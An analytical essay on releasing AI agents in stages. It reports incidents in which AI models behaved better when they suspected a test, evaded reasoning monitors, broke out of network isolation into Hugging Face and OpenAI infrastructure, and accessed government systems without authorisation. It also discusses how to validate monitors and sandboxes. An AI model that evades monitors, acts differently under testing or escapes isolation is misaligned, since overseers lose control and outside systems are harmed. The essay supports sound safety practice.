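The best argument for releasing agents in stages is that use reveals failures that tests miss. A test covers situations that someone thought of and often lasts minutes, while an employee may leave an agent running for days with access to dozens of systems. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed the behaviour that staff later saw in the long-running model.

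This argument is stronger for models that recognise tests. If GPT-6.2 Astra behaves more carefully when it suspects a test, its test results will look better than its ordinary work. Staff using it on real tasks may see its behaviour more accurately, but they still have to notice problems. The system card reports that GPT-6.2 is better than GPT-6 at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, at least in some tests. A month of internal use with no detected problems would therefore be weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

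Mowshowitz makes a related objection in thezvi, where he responds to the July account. He argues that a developer who keeps patching each new problem is "sitting on a time bomb". Patches deal with failures someone has noticed. If the model still tends to get round limits, it may next do so in a way that nobody has a test for, when it is more capable and has access to more systems.

Some of OpenAI's fixes were more general than these patches. Training the model to remember instructions for longer should help with instructions that have never caused an incident, and a monitor that looks for evasion in general doesn't need prior examples of each method. OpenAI could test how well its safeguards generalize by developing them on half of the incidents and trying them on the other half. If they caught far fewer incidents in the second half, Mowshowitz's objection would be much stronger. The published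 replay doesn't test this, because it used situations in which OpenAI already knew the model had misbehaved.

### Rare failures and new models

A small stage has too few trials to rule out rare, severe failures. Suppose a company's employees run 1,000 agent sessions a week for three weeks without a severe failure. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000. If customers then run a million sessions a week, up to 1,000 a week could fail severely.

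One response is to count the more common events that come before a severe failure. Suppose the agents in those 3,000 sessions tried to get around a restriction 60 times, and the monitor stopped 57 of the attempts. About 1 session in 1,000 would then include a successful attempt. If a sandbox independently contains 90% of those, the rate falls to 1 in 10,000. Showing that rate directly would take 30,000 clean sessions. But this estimate assumes that the two safeguards fail independently. A persistent model that gets past one may also be good at getting past the other, in which case the true rate would be higher.

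Another approach is to design tests that make the failures more common. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible cybersecurity tasks, with tempting targets nearby. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went for those targets in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs with OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Some of the institute's tasks were also difficult or impossible to complete as set.

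A few dozen trials are enough to compare two models under pressure, because failures are so frequent. These tests don't measure the failure rate in ordinary work, where most tasks are possible and aren't designed to provoke failure. Astra's lack of failures is encouraging, but OpenAI had changed both its training and its tests after the same incident, so the model might still fail in a situation that looks different.

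Each new model also makes the evidence from the previous one less useful. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 11 weeks after OpenAI announced its plans for GPT-6, and was worse in some respects and better in others. A company that had spent those 11 weeks checking GPT-6 on its own tasks would have to repeat much of the work. In a similar situation, when a permit's conditions change, California requires a car maker to complete half the original test mileage. An agent may need more retesting than that, because a new model can change how it approaches every task.

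Tests, monitors and emergency procedures developed for one model can be reused for later ones. OpenAI can run the tests it based on the long-running model's incidents on every later model, and staff who have paused one agent will be quicker to pause another. But a monitor that worked on the old model may not work on one that is better at evading it. The developer should therefore retest the monitor on each new model, using planted violations, before treating weeks without alerts as evidence of safety.

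### Harm before release

Release stages between internal use and general access can't prevent harm that happens during internal use. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes such a case from July 2026. OpenAI ran models with reduced safeguards in internal cybersecurity tests to see the full extent of their capabilities. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

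OpenAI replies in its September post that, judging by later tests, the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the public version was safer than the one in the laboratory. Unlike the shop's chatbot, which does the least harm in shadow mode because it can't act, a dangerous model may do the most harm in its first tests, when it can act and the testers have deliberately removed its protections.

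Tests therefore need their own gate. Before August, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, not every run that used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out so it can find the gaps first.

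These changes reduced the danger without removing it. IT之家 reports that on 20 September, about two months after the Hugging Face incident, a research model in training got past the network isolation and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. The rollback worked, but it was needed because the network isolation had failed again.

By late November the discussion had moved to whether developers should build some models at all. Exame, citing Axios, reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described unreleased models as more capable and harder to control, and that some of these models might never reach the public. The options under discussion included keeping future models inside the companies and halting the training of more advanced ones, though only halting training would address harm during internal use.

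On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits that would require developers to show they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested comparing models partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text.

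OpenAI wants common standards because its own pause in September put it at a disadvantage. This concern is fair for any voluntary gate, since a company that waits can lose customers to one that doesn't. But perplexity doesn't measure whether a model stays within its instructions. It might help developers determine which models need stronger safeguards, but they would still need other evidence that the safeguards work.

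### What carries over from customer service

Starting small still works for agents, but the shop should limit which systems the agent can reach and how long it works without a check. Limiting the number of cases is less useful because a single task can affect every visitor to the shop's website. Because OpenAI's models forgot instructions in long sessions, good results in one-hour sessions wouldn't justify leaving the agent alone for a day.

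The shop might use stages like these for the agent that investigates late deliveries:

| Stage | What the agent can reach | Time between checks | Before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies of old records, with no internet access | 1 hour | Staff read every trajectory and find no attempt to get round a limit |
| 2 | Current records, which it can read but not change | 4 hours | The monitor catches planted violations, including new kinds |
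| 3 | Draft changes to the website, which a person publishes | 4 hours | Staff have checked the effects of earlier changes after 30 days |
| 4 | Small live changes that the shop can reverse | 8 hours | Standing conditions for going back to stage 3 |

The shop can use written gates for agents too, although it can't base them mainly on an error rate. When an agent finishes only 30 tasks in a month, and hardly any two are alike, a 3% failure rate means very little. Someone has to read the trajectories and judge how serious the problems are. The shop can still write down in advance what would stop the rollout, such as a single attempt to use someone else's password.

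Agents can also be rolled back, with the same limits as chatbots. People have to take over the work, and a rollback can't retract information that has already got out. When OpenAI's long-running model published its contest entry, the company quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries credited it, though the disclosure did no obvious harm.

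Comparing an old version with a new one is harder for agents than for chatbots. The shop could split 1,000 similar enquiries between two versions of its bot, but an investigation into last month's delays is a single task that can't be split this way. It could instead save the starting state of 20 past tasks and run each version on them several times, since the same agent may take a different route on each run. This would reveal large differences in behaviour, but the agents would be working on copies, and an agent that recognised this might behave differently than it would on a real task.

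Slow feedback is the hardest problem. A customer with a missing refund usually writes back within days, but the people affected by an agent's action may not know that an agent was involved. UA.News describes an OpenAI agent that gained access to an Australian government website on 18 June while researching healthcare spending, and then to three more government systems. The authorities criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to report this. That is about as long as the gap between GPT-6 Astra and its successor, so a company could replace a model before learning what it had done. The shop would have to look for such effects itself by reviewing a sample of finished tasks after one month and again after three, with a full record of what the agent accessed or changed.
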